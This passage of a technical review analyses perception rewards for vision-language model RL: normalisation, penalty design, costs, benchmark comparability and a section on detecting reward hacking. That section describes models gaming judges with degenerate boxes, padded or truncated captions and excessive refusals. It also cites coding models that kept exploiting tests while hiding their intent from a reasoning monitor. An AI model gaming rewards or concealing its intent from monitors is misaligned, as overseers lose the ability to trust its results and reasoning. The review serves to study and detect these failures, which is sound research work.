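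Normalising each reward separately can also distinguish responses that earn the same total for different reasons. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains models to write image captions, proves that GRPO can't do this once it has summed the rewards. Suppose a right answer and a good description each earn one point. Of five rollouts, one has a right answer but a bad description, three have wrong answers but good descriptions, and the last fails on both. GRPO gives the first four equal advantages. With separate normalisation and equal weights, the rollout with the right answer gets an advantage of +0.78 and the three with good descriptions get +0.32 each, because the rarer success counts for more.

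GDPO's drawback is that it gives noise more influence in groups that mix right and wrong answers. Perception scores that vary only between 0.59 and 0.61 barely affect GRPO's advantages in these groups, but GDPO stretches them to the same range as meaningful differences before applying the weight. A developer using a noisy judge could first set differences below a chosen size to zero.

Mixed groups can also cause problems under GRPO. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that rewards can offset each other and leave a very small standard deviation. For example, with equal weights, a right answer with a perception score of 0.1 gets a total reward of 1.1, while a wrong answer with a perception score of 1.0 gets 1.0. In a group of these two answers, GRPO would turn the 0.1 gap into advantages of +1 and −1.

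Another argument for separate normalisation is weaker. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) argues that a format reward can reach its maximum early, dominate the total and dilute the accuracy reward. But it can dilute the accuracy reward only while some rollouts still get the format wrong. Once every rollout earns the format reward, it raises each reward and the mean equally and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so it has no effect on GRPO's advantages.

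### Weights that act directly

A loss term bypasses the normalisation, so doubling PAPO's weight doubles that term's gradient. Even at a fixed weight, the term's share of the update can grow during training, because under plain GRPO more groups contain only right answers as the model improves. A weight that looks safe after 50 steps may therefore be too high later.

PEARL's weight also acts directly, because it multiplies a separate objective. Scores fell when the weight rose above 0.1, but Zhang and colleagues caution that the best value may depend on the learning rate, the number of rollouts and the length of training, which they didn't vary together.

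Results don't have to be sensitive to the exact setting of a direct weight. VPPO multiplies normalised advantages by a factor, and Huang and colleagues tested several ranges for it without the token filter. Ranges of 0.8 to 1.2 and 0.9 to 1.1 both averaged 55.9, compared with 55.0 for DAPO. Letting the upper limit vary by batch gave averages of 56.2 and 56.3. The lower limits are all fairly close to 1, and the factors can't reverse an advantage's sign, so less can go wrong than with an unbounded loss term.

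### A penalty that made right answers worse than wrong ones

Xu varied both the strength and the timing of a signal in the video experiment mentioned earlier. Qwen3-VL-8B learned to answer questions about videos with GRPO, while its vision encoder stayed frozen. For each training response, the model also answered with the video's frames in random order. The reward was

$$r=0.9a+0.1f-\lambda h$$

where $a$ is 1 for a right answer, $f$ is 1 for correct formatting, and $h$ is 1 if the answer is right and stays the same after the shuffle. The penalty is meant to discourage the model from answering without following the order of events.

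Xu tested the model on 640 new questions about the order or progression of events, each with five options. The shortcut score is the share of answers that stay the same when the frames are shuffled. A model that guessed at random on the shuffled videos would score about 0.2. Xu also reports accuracy and the share of answers that were both right and unchanged, and the other shares follow by subtraction:

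| Strength $\lambda$ | Shortcut score | Accuracy | Right, unchanged | Right, changed | Wrong, unchanged | Wrong, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

As the penalty strength rose from 0 to 2, accuracy fell by 0.27 and the shortcut score fell by 0.43. Xu takes this gap as a sign that the penalty removed accuracy inflated by the shortcut and left a core of answers based on the video. However, right answers accounted for only 0.13 of the 0.43 rise in the share of answers that changed with the shuffle, while wrong answers accounted for the other 0.30. Even at strength 2, most of the right answers stayed the same after the shuffle.

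The reward formula offers another explanation for the lost accuracy. These are the rewards for a well-formatted answer:

| Answer | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, changes after shuffle | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right, stays the same | 1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At strength 1, a wrong answer gets a higher reward than a right answer that stays the same after the shuffle. Normalisation makes that small difference much larger. If four rollouts give right, unchanged answers and the fifth is wrong, the right answers each get an advantage of −0.5 and the wrong one gets +2.0. Strength 2 gives the same advantages.

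The two strengths have different effects when a group also contains a right answer that changes. For example, in a group with one such answer, two right answers that stay the same and two wrong ones, each wrong answer gets −0.37 at strength 1 and +0.34 at strength 2. Training therefore makes the wrong answers more likely at strength 2.

The model may therefore have lost accuracy because training rewarded wrong answers, not only because it gave up a shortcut. Right, unchanged answers earn less than wrong ones when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.9, as both of Xu's non-zero strengths do. A run at $\lambda = 0.5$ would help separate the two explanations, because a right, unchanged answer would still earn 0.5, more than a wrong one. In the group with four right, unchanged answers and one wrong answer, the right answers would get an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong one −2.0.

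The penalty also makes little sense for questions that don't depend on frame order. Shuffling the frames doesn't change the colour of a car, so a model that perceives the video accurately should give the same answer when asked about it. Even a question about order may be answerable from one frame, such as one showing a child with wet hair beside a pool. Before using this penalty, a developer could shuffle the frames for a strong model or a person and keep only the questions they can no longer answer reliably. Questions about which of two events came first allow a stricter test, because reversing the events reverses the right answer. The developer could then reward the model for answering both versions correctly.

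The shortcut score has a related weakness because it tests the model with the same shuffling that the penalty trains against. Testing with a different alteration, such as replacing a key segment of the video, would show whether the model had learned to follow events or only to react to shuffled frames.

### When to apply the signal

Without the penalty, the shortcut score stayed between about 0.75 and 0.78 until step 16, then rose to 0.91, mostly by step 24. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve. Someone who evaluated this model every 50 steps would have missed the change.

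Xu then resumed training from three checkpoints of the unpenalised run and applied the penalty at strength 1 for 50 steps. Starting the penalty before the rise brought the score down to 0.60. Starting during the rise left it at roughly 0.74 to 0.78, and starting afterwards left it between 0.78 and 0.88. Xu concludes that a penalty works best if it begins before the shortcut forms.

Xu's main strength-1 run complicates that conclusion. It had the penalty from the beginning, yet its shortcut score still climbed to about 0.89 before falling to 0.67. Starting the penalty early didn't reliably prevent the shortcut, but the same penalty eventually reversed it. That run lasted 150 steps, so the late intervention might also have worked if it had run for more than 50 steps. Xu used one model, one kind of penalty and a single run for each penalised condition, and presents the work as a case study.

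Some methods deliberately start with a weak signal. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* gradually increases the weight of an extra reward based on a knowledge graph, a set of linked facts. The method normalises its rewards separately. If it summed them first, as GRPO usually does, the schedule would have no effect in groups where every answer was right. A slow increase gives the model time to learn the basic task, but in Xu's setting the extra reward might not reach full strength until after the shortcut had formed. Neither paper compares the two schedules on the same task.

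### What the signals cost

A developer who adds a perception signal pays for labels once and can reuse them, but has to repeat any extra model passes and judge calls in every run, including runs that only test a different weight for the signal.

| Extra requirement | Examples | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass with an altered image | PAPO, VPPO | 19% to 42% more time per step for PAPO; about 10% more training time for VPPO |
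| Extra generated responses | PEARL, Xu's penalty | Five short responses per question for PEARL; a second answer per rollout for Xu |
| Judge calls | Perception-R1, PeRL-VL | 44.5% more time per step for Perception-R1, plus GPUs for the judge |
| Labels | Perception-R1, PEARL, TreeVGR | About 1.1 million generated tokens for Perception-R1; GPT-4.1 questions for each PEARL problem; boxes for TreeVGR |
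| Cold-start examples | SpatialCORE, Vision-SR1, TreeVGR | 1,000, 9,000 and 35,000 examples |
| Attention weights | VAttnPO, Faithful-MR1 | Extra computation or memory, because fast attention software doesn't store the weights |

PAPO's extra computation is substantial. Wang and colleagues measured the average time per training step:

| Model | GPUs | GRPO | PAPO | Increase | Time in the extra forward pass |
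|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 2 H100s | 360.9 s | 428.1 s | 18.6% | 48.8 s |
| 7B | 4 H100s | 258.5 s | 367.1 s | 42.0% | 49.7 s |

The overhead reportedly comes mainly from the forward pass with the masked image. That pass accounts for 73% of the added time for the 3B model but only 46% for the 7B model. Some of the rest may come from computing gradients for the additional loss terms.

VPPO doesn't have to compute gradients through its masked forward pass. Huang and colleagues report that it raised total training time from 15.5 to 17.0 hours for the 7B model and from 91.2 to 100.3 hours for the 32B. On the larger model's 32 GPUs, that is about 290 extra GPU-hours. The percentage increases for PAPO and VPPO aren't directly comparable, because VPPO's baseline was DAPO, which already takes extra time to sample groups with mixed rewards.

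Using a judge model can add more GPU-hours than the increase in training time suggests. In Perception-R1, an average step took 154.3 seconds, including 47.5 for the judge, so the judge made the average step 44.5% longer. Xiao and colleagues report a total of 167.4 GPU-hours, but they count the judge's eight GPUs only while they are working, and those GPUs were idle 69% of the time. Reserving all 16 GPUs for the 16-hour run takes 256 GPU-hours, while the same number of steps without the judge would take about 89 on the eight training GPUs. A developer with no other use for the idle GPUs therefore needs almost three times as many GPU-hours to train with the judge.

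Zhang and colleagues report that PEARL trained faster than DAPO on 16 H800 GPUs, even though it generates five additional responses per question. The extra responses are short, the gate avoids generating some full solutions, and the looser filter discards fewer groups that then need replacing. Plain GRPO has no such filter, so PEARL might not have the same advantage over it. Xu's penalty needs a second full response for every rollout, which could nearly double generation time.

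Larger datasets take more tokens to label. Perception-R1 needed about 530 generated tokens for each of the 2,101 problems it started with. At that rate, preparing the roughly 39,000 questions in ViRL39K would take about 21 million tokens. Box labels can be harder to obtain. Zhang and colleagues argue that methods in which a model selects image regions usually need carefully curated training data, although Ground-R1 learned to select regions without box labels.

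Cold starts vary even more. Xiao and colleagues estimate that Vision-R1, a reasoning model trained without a perception reward, used 200,000 worked examples containing 134 million generated tokens for its cold start. Fine-tuning on them took about 320 H800 GPU-hours before reinforcement learning. Perception-R1 skipped this stage.

Huang and colleagues also tried using the extra computation for ordinary training. They ran DAPO for the same 17.0 hours as VPPO, but DAPO's average stayed at 55.0, compared with 57.5 for VPPO. Sampling more than eight responses per question helped VPPO little. It averaged 56.5 with five responses, 57.5 with eight and 57.7 with 16, and going from eight to 16 doubles the computation needed to generate them.

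## Detecting reward hacking

The reward can rise during training because the model is reading images better or because it has found an easier way to get a high score. The reward curve looks the same in both cases, so a rising reward does not prove that a perception signal is working.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to lost information. A reward reduces many qualities of a response to one number, so very different responses can get the same score, as with the rollout in which the model read the circle diagram and the one in which it guessed. Training then favours whichever kind of response the model produces more easily.

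One survey describes three patterns of reward hacking in models that take images. A model can guess from the question's text and invent visual details to match. It can reach the right answer through contradictory or padded reasoning. It can also exploit a particular metric, for example by drawing a box that covers a single pixel or the whole image. A tiny box can pass a test of whether its centre lies on the target, and a huge one can pass a test of whether it contains the target. Neither earns much IoU. For example, if the target fills 5% of the image, a box around the whole image scores only 0.05.

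### Three rewards for the same task

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much hacking depends on the reward. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters on questions about images. The model should answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. Each model went through supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO with one of three rewards:

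- The outcome-only reward looks for refusal phrases. On a harmless question, any answer gets 1.5 points and a refusal gets −1.5. On a risky question, a refusal gets 3 points and any answer gets −3.
- The answer-aware reward gives refusals less weight and adds up to 3 points for using words from a reference answer.
- The evidence-aware reward also adds points for words on a list of things visible in the image. It subtracts points for words found in neither the list nor the reference answer.

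All three subtract 0.01 points per word and add 0.1 for responses longer than five words. Under the outcome-only reward, a false six-word answer to a harmless question therefore earns 1.54 points, while a correct 150-word answer earns 0.10.

Yao and colleagues attribute this reward's failures mainly to excessive refusals, which they explain by the fact that a correct choice earns 6 points on a risky question but only 3 on a harmless one. But GRPO compares responses to one question at a time, and dividing by the standard deviation largely cancels that difference. The length penalty may matter more. When all eight responses answer a harmless question, their rewards differ mainly because of length, so the shortest response gets the highest advantage whether or not it is correct.

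### Two hacking rates, worked on ten responses

A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the trained models' responses. It labelled a response as hacking if it was generic, ignored the question, refused without good reason or put looking safe ahead of being useful. The reward hacking rate (RHR) is the share of responses with this label. The newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR) is the same share, but only among questions where the reward rose from the fine-tuned model (SFT) to the model after reinforcement learning (RL):

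$$\mathrm{RHR}=\Pr[\text{hacking}],\qquad \mathrm{NRFR}=\Pr[\text{hacking}\mid r_{\mathrm{RL}}>r_{\mathrm{SFT}}]$$

These are invented results for ten questions:

| Question | Reward before RL | Reward after RL | Hacking before | Hacking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.4 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.2 | No | No |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1.3 | Yes | No |
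| 6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | No | No |
| 7 | 1.4 | 1.1 | No | No |
| 8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | No | No |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.9 | No | No |

Four of the ten final responses hack the reward, so the RHR is 40%. The reward rose on questions 1 to 5, and three of those five responses hack the reward, so the NRFR is 60%.

Yao and colleagues found the NRFR above the RHR in several settings and concluded that reinforcement learning actively creates failures. The gap shows that higher rewards went disproportionately to bad responses, but it can't show whether training created those failures, because neither rate uses the "hacking before" column. In this example, four responses were hacking before training and four afterwards, because training introduced one failure (question 3) and removed another (question 5). A developer should label the responses from before and after training, then count the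 failures introduced and the failures removed.

A second test gives better evidence that training did harm. The judge compared responses from before and after reinforcement learning side by side and scored each from 0 to 10. The 2B model's average score fell by 0.98 points after training with the outcome-only reward.

### Results by reward, size and algorithm

These are the hacking rates on 320 test questions:

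| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware, keyword check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Comparing the response with a reference answer helped at every model size. Larger models hacked less under every reward, but size did not make up for a bad reward. After outcome-only training, 54.9% of the 32B model's responses scored lower than its responses from before reinforcement learning. With the answer-aware reward, the average score rose at every size, but 26.4% of the 32B model's responses still scored lower. Some of these declines may be random variation, which a developer could measure by having the judge compare two responses from the same model.

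Adding ambiguous questions to training and testing raised the 2B model's hacking rate from 42.6% to 48.1%. On these questions, the outcome-only reward gives 2 points for refusing and 0.5 for answering, so a model earns more by always refusing.

Yao and colleagues compared algorithms using a deliberately bad reward. It gives 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, 1 point for other responses containing "sorry" or "cannot", and −1 for everything else, with a further deduction for length. GRPO's hacking rate was 48% to 53% across model sizes. RLOO's was 67% to 68%; it compares each response's reward with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% at 2B to 48.5% at 4B and 45.5% at 8B.

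The division helps explain GRPO's resistance. If one of eight responses earns 5 points and the rest earn −1, the top response's advantage is 2.65 under GRPO and 6 under RLOO. Raising the top reward to 50 leaves the GRPO advantage unchanged but increases the RLOO advantage to 51. However, GRPO was also the slowest to raise the reward in the 2B runs. It may be slow to learn from a good reward too, so a fairer test would compare the algorithms at equal reward.

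The DAPO result is harder to interpret because Yao and colleagues attribute it to DAPO's separate upper and lower clipping limits, but list a single clip range of 0.2 for that run.

### Does the verifier's reliability decide the outcome?

The evidence-aware reward did worse than the answer-aware one at every size. Yao and colleagues suggest that models learned to name visible objects without using them. On chart questions, they also had Qwen3-VL-235B check whether each response's claims matched the image, which lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps when the verifier is reliable but otherwise does harm.

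That explanation is plausible, but the two comparisons differ in task as well as verifier. The keyword check might have worked on charts, where the answer often depends on visible words and numbers, and the judge might have failed on safety questions. Yao and colleagues also didn't measure how often either verifier was right.

The differences are small too. At 2B, the keyword check added 2.2 points, or about seven responses out of 320. The average increase across the four sizes was 2.6 points, with a rough 95% interval from −0.4 to 5.6. The evidence is stronger when ambiguous questions are included: the 2B model's rate rose from 30.6% to 36.7%, or by about 31 responses out of 512. Yao and colleagues don't give the number of test questions for charts. Detecting a drop from 10.0% to 8.5% with 80% power would take nearly 6,000 independent questions per condition.

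The chart result is also uncertain because the same judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, rewarded the model during training and evaluated it afterwards. If the model learned to write claims that this judge wrongly accepts, the evaluation could miss the hacking. One appendix states that the evaluator took no part in training, which contradicts the definition of the chart reward. The published criteria for hacking also focus on refusals and generic answers, so a specific answer with an invented bar height meets none of them.

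A better experiment would vary only the verifier, keeping the model, training questions and reward weights fixed. It would compare training with no visual check, a keyword check, a judge, and the same judge with errors added at known rates. Some of those errors should be random and others should follow a pattern, such as accepting any response that names a visible object. People or judges from other model families would then score the results from several seeds on both kinds of task.

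In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) ran much of this experiment without images. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with a list of criteria for the answer, and changed only the model that checked answers against the criteria. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of each.

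Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit and measured the share that the whole panel rejected. With the weak verifier, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed at 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science. This is good evidence that the verifier's reliability matters, at least for text.

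But a reliable verifier can't make up for an incomplete list of criteria. Judges who didn't see the criteria preferred the original model's answers to those of the model trained with the strong verifier. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise. A perception reward that counts true statements and ignores false ones carries the same risk.

Average accuracy also doesn't show which of a judge's mistakes a model will find. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small text model on mathematics problems with language models as judges. One judge was 97.9% accurate and another 93.3%. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs, but the less accurate judge in only one.

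One way to predict which faulty pattern a model will exploit first is to calculate each pattern's exposure, which is how often the untrained model produces it multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. Suppose a model samples 256 responses per step. A pattern that appears in 2% of them and passes 60% of the time earns about 3.1 rewards per step, while one that appears in 1% and passes 90% of the time earns about 2.3. The first is the greater danger, even though the judge catches it more often. In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of those runs.

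Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune the model to produce the faulty patterns, because it rarely produced them on its own. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where a false pass is often the only rewarded response in its group and so gets a large advantage.

### When the judge can see the image

Reward hacking can occur even when the judge receives the image. In *CapRL++*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to write captions, using two different visual judges. One gave short captions higher scores, and the model's captions shrank until it wrote only ":description". The other, an untrained copy of the same model, gave long captions higher scores, and the model filled its captions with text largely unrelated to the image.

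Yang and colleagues measured caption quality by having a text-only model answer questions from the captions. The average score over 11 benchmarks was 39.9 before training, 38.4 after training with the first judge and 42.5 after training with the second. A model can therefore improve overall while exploiting its judge. Training with a reward based on answering questions from the caption gave an average of 48.3, but the evaluation favours this reward because the two work in much the same way.

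A model can exploit that reward too by writing longer captions, which are likely to answer more questions. CapRL++ therefore adds a length term that gives full credit up to 2,048 tokens and none beyond 3,072. It also keeps a question only if a filtering model answers it correctly with the image and wrongly without it.

The same problem affects robots. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used a VLM to judge whether a simulated robot had completed its task. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never succeeded, because the VLM kept reporting success too early.

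One way to reduce false passes is to run the judge several times and give a reward only if every run returns a pass. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of models that operate computer screens, describes a system, ZeroGUI, that does this with screenshots. If a judge wrongly passes 20% of failed attempts and its errors are independent across runs, requiring three passes reduces that rate to 0.8%. In practice, a judge tends to repeat its mistakes on the same image, so the reduction will be smaller.

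### Monitoring a training run

A developer can look for hacking in five steps:

1. Audit the scorer before training. Collect faulty responses from the untrained model, such as generic descriptions and misread numbers. For each type of fault, multiply how often the model produces it by how often the scorer accepts it.
2. Track an independent score beside the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives a protocol in which the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family both grade held-out responses every 20 steps. The warning sign is a widening gap between their scores.
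3. Test with the images removed and swapped. If accuracy rises by ten points with images and nine without, the model probably didn't need better perception for most of the gain. For the swap, use pairs of images that give the same question different answers, and check whether the model's answer changes correctly.
4. Read samples. Include random responses as well as those whose reward rose most while the independent score fell. If 5% of responses contain an exploit, 60 random ones have about a 95% chance of including at least one.
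5. Watch for early saturation. A perception reward that rises quickly and levels off while accuracy lags may mean that the model has learned to satisfy a weak judge, as happened with Perception-R1's 7B judge.

The second step works because a fixed bias moves one judge's curve up or down without making the gap grow. But if the two judges share a bias, such as giving longer responses higher scores, both curves will rise as responses get longer, and the gap may stay the same. A small set of responses graded by people guards against this.

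Image swaps can test the judge as well as the model. The developer has the judge score the same descriptions with the correct images and then with unrelated ones. If the average score is 0.85 with the correct images and 0.80 with the unrelated ones, the judge is mostly rewarding the writing.

Early saturation of the reward justifies investigation but doesn't prove hacking, because a reward can also level off while perception keeps improving, as it did on Ye and colleagues' plot questions. The independent score and the image tests can distinguish that case from hacking.

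Checks should be frequent at the start, because a shortcut can form within a few steps, as in Xu's video experiment.

Researchers should also use the independent score to decide when to stop training. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, the training reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so it did not reveal any decline. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak verifier scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

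If a useful monitor is also used as a reward, the model may learn to satisfy the monitor too. Wang and colleagues describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which coding models trained this way kept exploiting their tests but kept their intentions out of their written reasoning.

A developer can test the monitoring for reward hacking by planting a known flaw in the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with text, using a judge that gives higher scores to self-praising responses. For a visual judge, the flaw could be a bonus for naming any common object. If the monitoring doesn't detect the model exploiting the flaw, the developer shouldn't rely on it in a real run.

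Each kind of signal also needs its own check. Several exploits in the table, including extra boxes and incoherent text, have appeared in training. Others are risks that follow from how the reward works. For instance, *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) warns that even a judge that checks captions claim by claim may reward a model for repeating safe details or hedging.

| Signal | Typical exploit | What to check |
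|---|---|---|
| List of facts | Repetition, or wording that a weak judge accepts | False and repeated statements per response |
| Judge that sees the image | Very short, very long or safely vague descriptions | The judge's score with the wrong image |
| Description that must be enough to answer | Putting the answer in the description, or padding it | Leaked answers and length |
| Separate questions about the image | Guessing from common patterns | Accuracy without the image |
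| Labelled boxes | Extra boxes or boxes of extreme size | Number and area of boxes |
| Bonus for zooming in | Zooming in anywhere | Accuracy after swapping the crop |
| Dependence on the image | Incoherent text that changes sharply under a mask | Accuracy, entropy and samples |
| Penalty for ignoring frame order | Switching to wrong answers | Accuracy with the frames in order |

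## Comparing methods on equal terms

The untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 39.0 on MathVerse in the VPPO paper by Huang and colleagues, 41.1 in the PEARL paper by Zhang and colleagues and 47.4 in the Perception-R1 paper by Xiao and colleagues. The model is the same, so the 8.4-point spread comes from how each team ran the test. That spread is larger than the gain any of their methods made over GRPO on this benchmark.

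### One benchmark, three tests

MathVerse's usual test set has 788 problems, each in five versions that shift information from the text into the diagram. In the Vision-Only version, even the question is part of the image. Zhang and colleagues use only that version, while Xiao and colleagues use all five. Huang and colleagues leave out questions that a program can't mark by exact match.

| | VPPO | PEARL | Perception-R1 |
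|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | ViRL39K | ViRL39K | Geometry3K |
| Answers per question | Eight, sampled | One, greedy | One, greedy |
| Untrained model | 39.0 | 41.1 | 47.4 |
| GRPO | 66.5 | 46.4 | 51.3 |
| Full method | 71.6 | 50.8 | 54.3 |
| GRPO's gain over untrained model | 27.5 | 5.3 | 3.9 |
| Method's gain over GRPO | 5.1 | 4.4 | 3.0 |

Huang and colleagues sample at a temperature of 1.0, so the model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. In greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable next token.

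The same training can look more effective when a model is scored on sampled answers than on greedy ones. Suppose that before training, a model has a 60% chance of sampling the right answer to a question, and greedy decoding also gives that answer. If training raises the chance to 95%, the average sampled score rises from 0.60 to 0.95, while the greedy score stays at 1.

Results on MathVision fit this explanation. The untrained model scores 25.4 and 25.1 in the two papers that use greedy decoding, but only 18.4 in the VPPO paper. After GRPO on ViRL39K, the scores are almost equal, at 30.5 in the PEARL paper and 30.7 in the VPPO paper. GRPO therefore appears to gain 5.1 points in the PEARL paper and 12.3 in the VPPO paper. Exact-match marking may contribute to this difference, since an untrained model can lose points by putting a right answer in the wrong format.

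PEARL and Perception-R1 can be compared more closely because both teams also trained on Geometry3K and reported greedy-decoding scores on the Vision-Only questions. Perception-R1 scored 50.1, against 47.1 for its GRPO baseline, and PEARL scored 44.9, against 44.4 for its own. PEARL gained 4.4 points over GRPO on these questions when trained on ViRL39K, so that larger gain seems to depend on the dataset. The two GRPO runs still differ by 2.7 points, so the training settings weren't equal, and Perception-R1's gain includes the effect of its repetition penalty.

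### PAPO's gain over a collapsed baseline

PAPO's largest overall gain, 17.5%, comes from adding it to DAPO on the 7B model. Wang and colleagues calculate this figure by averaging the percentage gains on nine scores. The average score rose 8.2 points, from 55.0 to 63.2. But the plain DAPO run had collapsed, and it lacked the entropy penalties that the PAPO run used.

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues add an entropy penalty to the baseline, with the same weight of 0.03:

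| Training, 7B model | Five general scores | Four vision-dependent scores | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 57.6 | 51.8 | 55.0 |
| DAPO with entropy penalty | 64.8 | 59.1 | 62.3 |
| DAPO with PAPO | 65.8 | 59.8 | 63.2 |

The penalty accounts for 7.3 of the 8.2 points, leaving a gain of 0.9 points, or about 1.4%. This remaining gain is smaller on the vision-dependent scores (0.7 points) than on the general ones (1.1), even though Wang and colleagues cite larger gains on vision-dependent tasks as a sign of better perception.

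A stronger penalty might close the gap, since this one only delayed the baseline's collapse. Huang and colleagues also saw DAPO collapse and tried several penalty weights. Their runs averaged 49.0 without a penalty, 52.7 at 0.02, 54.3 at 0.04, and 55.0 at both 0.06 and 0.08. If Wang and colleagues' setup responds similarly, raising the weight from 0.03 to 0.06 could add more than 0.9 points.

Some of PAPO's other results have the same imbalance. With GRPO on the 7B model and DAPO on the 3B model, the PAPO runs had entropy penalties and the baselines didn't. The GRPO comparisons on two smaller models are cleaner because neither run had the penalties. PAPO scored 2.0 points higher than the baseline on Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 2.5 points higher on Qwen3-VL-2B (49.3 versus 46.8).

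### Scores carried over from another paper

In Huang and colleagues' main table, DAPO with an entropy penalty averages 55.0 and PAPO on DAPO averages 55.3, which also suggests that PAPO has little advantage over a stable DAPO. However, the comparison isn't a full rerun. Six of PAPO's eight scores match, after rounding, those Wang and colleagues published, and Huang and colleagues mark only the other two as their own reproductions.

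It also mixes training settings. Wang and colleagues sampled five responses per question when training PAPO, while Huang and colleagues sampled eight for DAPO and VPPO. Going from five to eight raised VPPO's average by a point, so PAPO might also have scored higher with eight. When both methods use five, VPPO's lead over PAPO shrinks from 2.2 points to 1.2.

Six of the eight GRPO scores also match Wang and colleagues' figures. When Huang and colleagues added VPPO to GRPO, the average rose by 1.7 points, from 53.1 to 54.8. If the VPPO run used their default of eight responses, the extra responses alone could explain more than half of that gain.

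### PEARL's test of its rivals

Zhang and colleagues compare PEARL with PAPO and Vision-SR1 at two model sizes. These are averages over six benchmarks:

| Training | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 31.8 | 40.1 |
| GRPO | 34.8 | 44.2 |
| DAPO | 36.6 | 45.1 |
| PAPO on GRPO | 36.0 | 45.8 |
| PAPO on DAPO | 39.2 | 44.4 |
| Vision-SR1 | 37.2 | 42.1 |
| PEARL | 39.8 | 47.9 |

With the 7B model, PAPO on DAPO scores below plain DAPO, and Vision-SR1 scores below both plain baselines. The methods may be weak, or the test may have put them at a disadvantage.

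At 7B, PAPO on DAPO trails plain DAPO by too little to need much explanation. Most of the gap comes from WeMath, where PAPO scores 38.5 and DAPO 40.7. The other five scores differ by at most a point. Together with Wang and colleagues' appendix, these scores suggest that PAPO adds little to a stable DAPO run at 7B. At 3B, however, PAPO on DAPO leads plain DAPO by 2.6 points.

Vision-SR1's deficit is harder to dismiss because it trails GRPO on five of the six benchmarks, although it beats both plain baselines at 3B. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the rival methods or downloaded released models. A downloaded model would have been trained on different questions. Vision-SR1 also learns to describe the image before reasoning, so a different prompt could lower its score. If they retrained the methods, the results depend on how well they tuned each one.

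NoisyRollout, which trains on distorted images, shows how much the choice of training data can affect a comparison. In Huang and colleagues' table, a 7B NoisyRollout model trained on Geometry3K averages 51.3, below GRPO's 53.1. When Wang and colleagues trained a 3B model with NoisyRollout on ViRL39K, it beat GRPO trained on the same data by 2.7 points. GRPO's lead in the 7B comparison comes largely from one benchmark, MMK12, where it scores 72.3 and NoisyRollout scores 50.0. NoisyRollout leads 51.8 to 40.2 on Geometry3K, whose training questions it had used, so the differences in the table reflect training data as much as method.

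*Faithful-MR1*, a paper by another team, analyzed MathVerse problems and found that Vision-SR1 answered almost exactly as many correctly as VPPO. This also suggests that Vision-SR1 isn't simply weak. Zhang and colleagues' result therefore raises doubts about how well Vision-SR1 transfers to other test conditions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the method's reward.

PEARL's gain looks smaller against DAPO, which is a better-matched baseline than GRPO because it also drops the KL penalty and filters questions. At 7B, PEARL leads DAPO by 2.8 points and GRPO by 3.7. At 3B, it leads the DAPO version of PAPO by only 0.6 points.

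### Results from other teams

Most outside evidence on PAPO and VPPO comes from teams with a competing method. The table compares the gains in the original papers with those in rival papers, all for 7B models:

| Comparison | Gain in the original paper | Gain in a rival's paper |
|---|---|---|
| PAPO over GRPO | +2.9 | +1.6 (PEARL), +1.0 (PEAR) |
| PAPO on DAPO over DAPO | +0.9 with a regularised baseline | −0.7 (PEARL) |
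| VPPO over DAPO | +2.5 | +1.4 (PGPO) |
| VPPO over GRPO | +4.4 | +1.6 (Faithful-MR1) |

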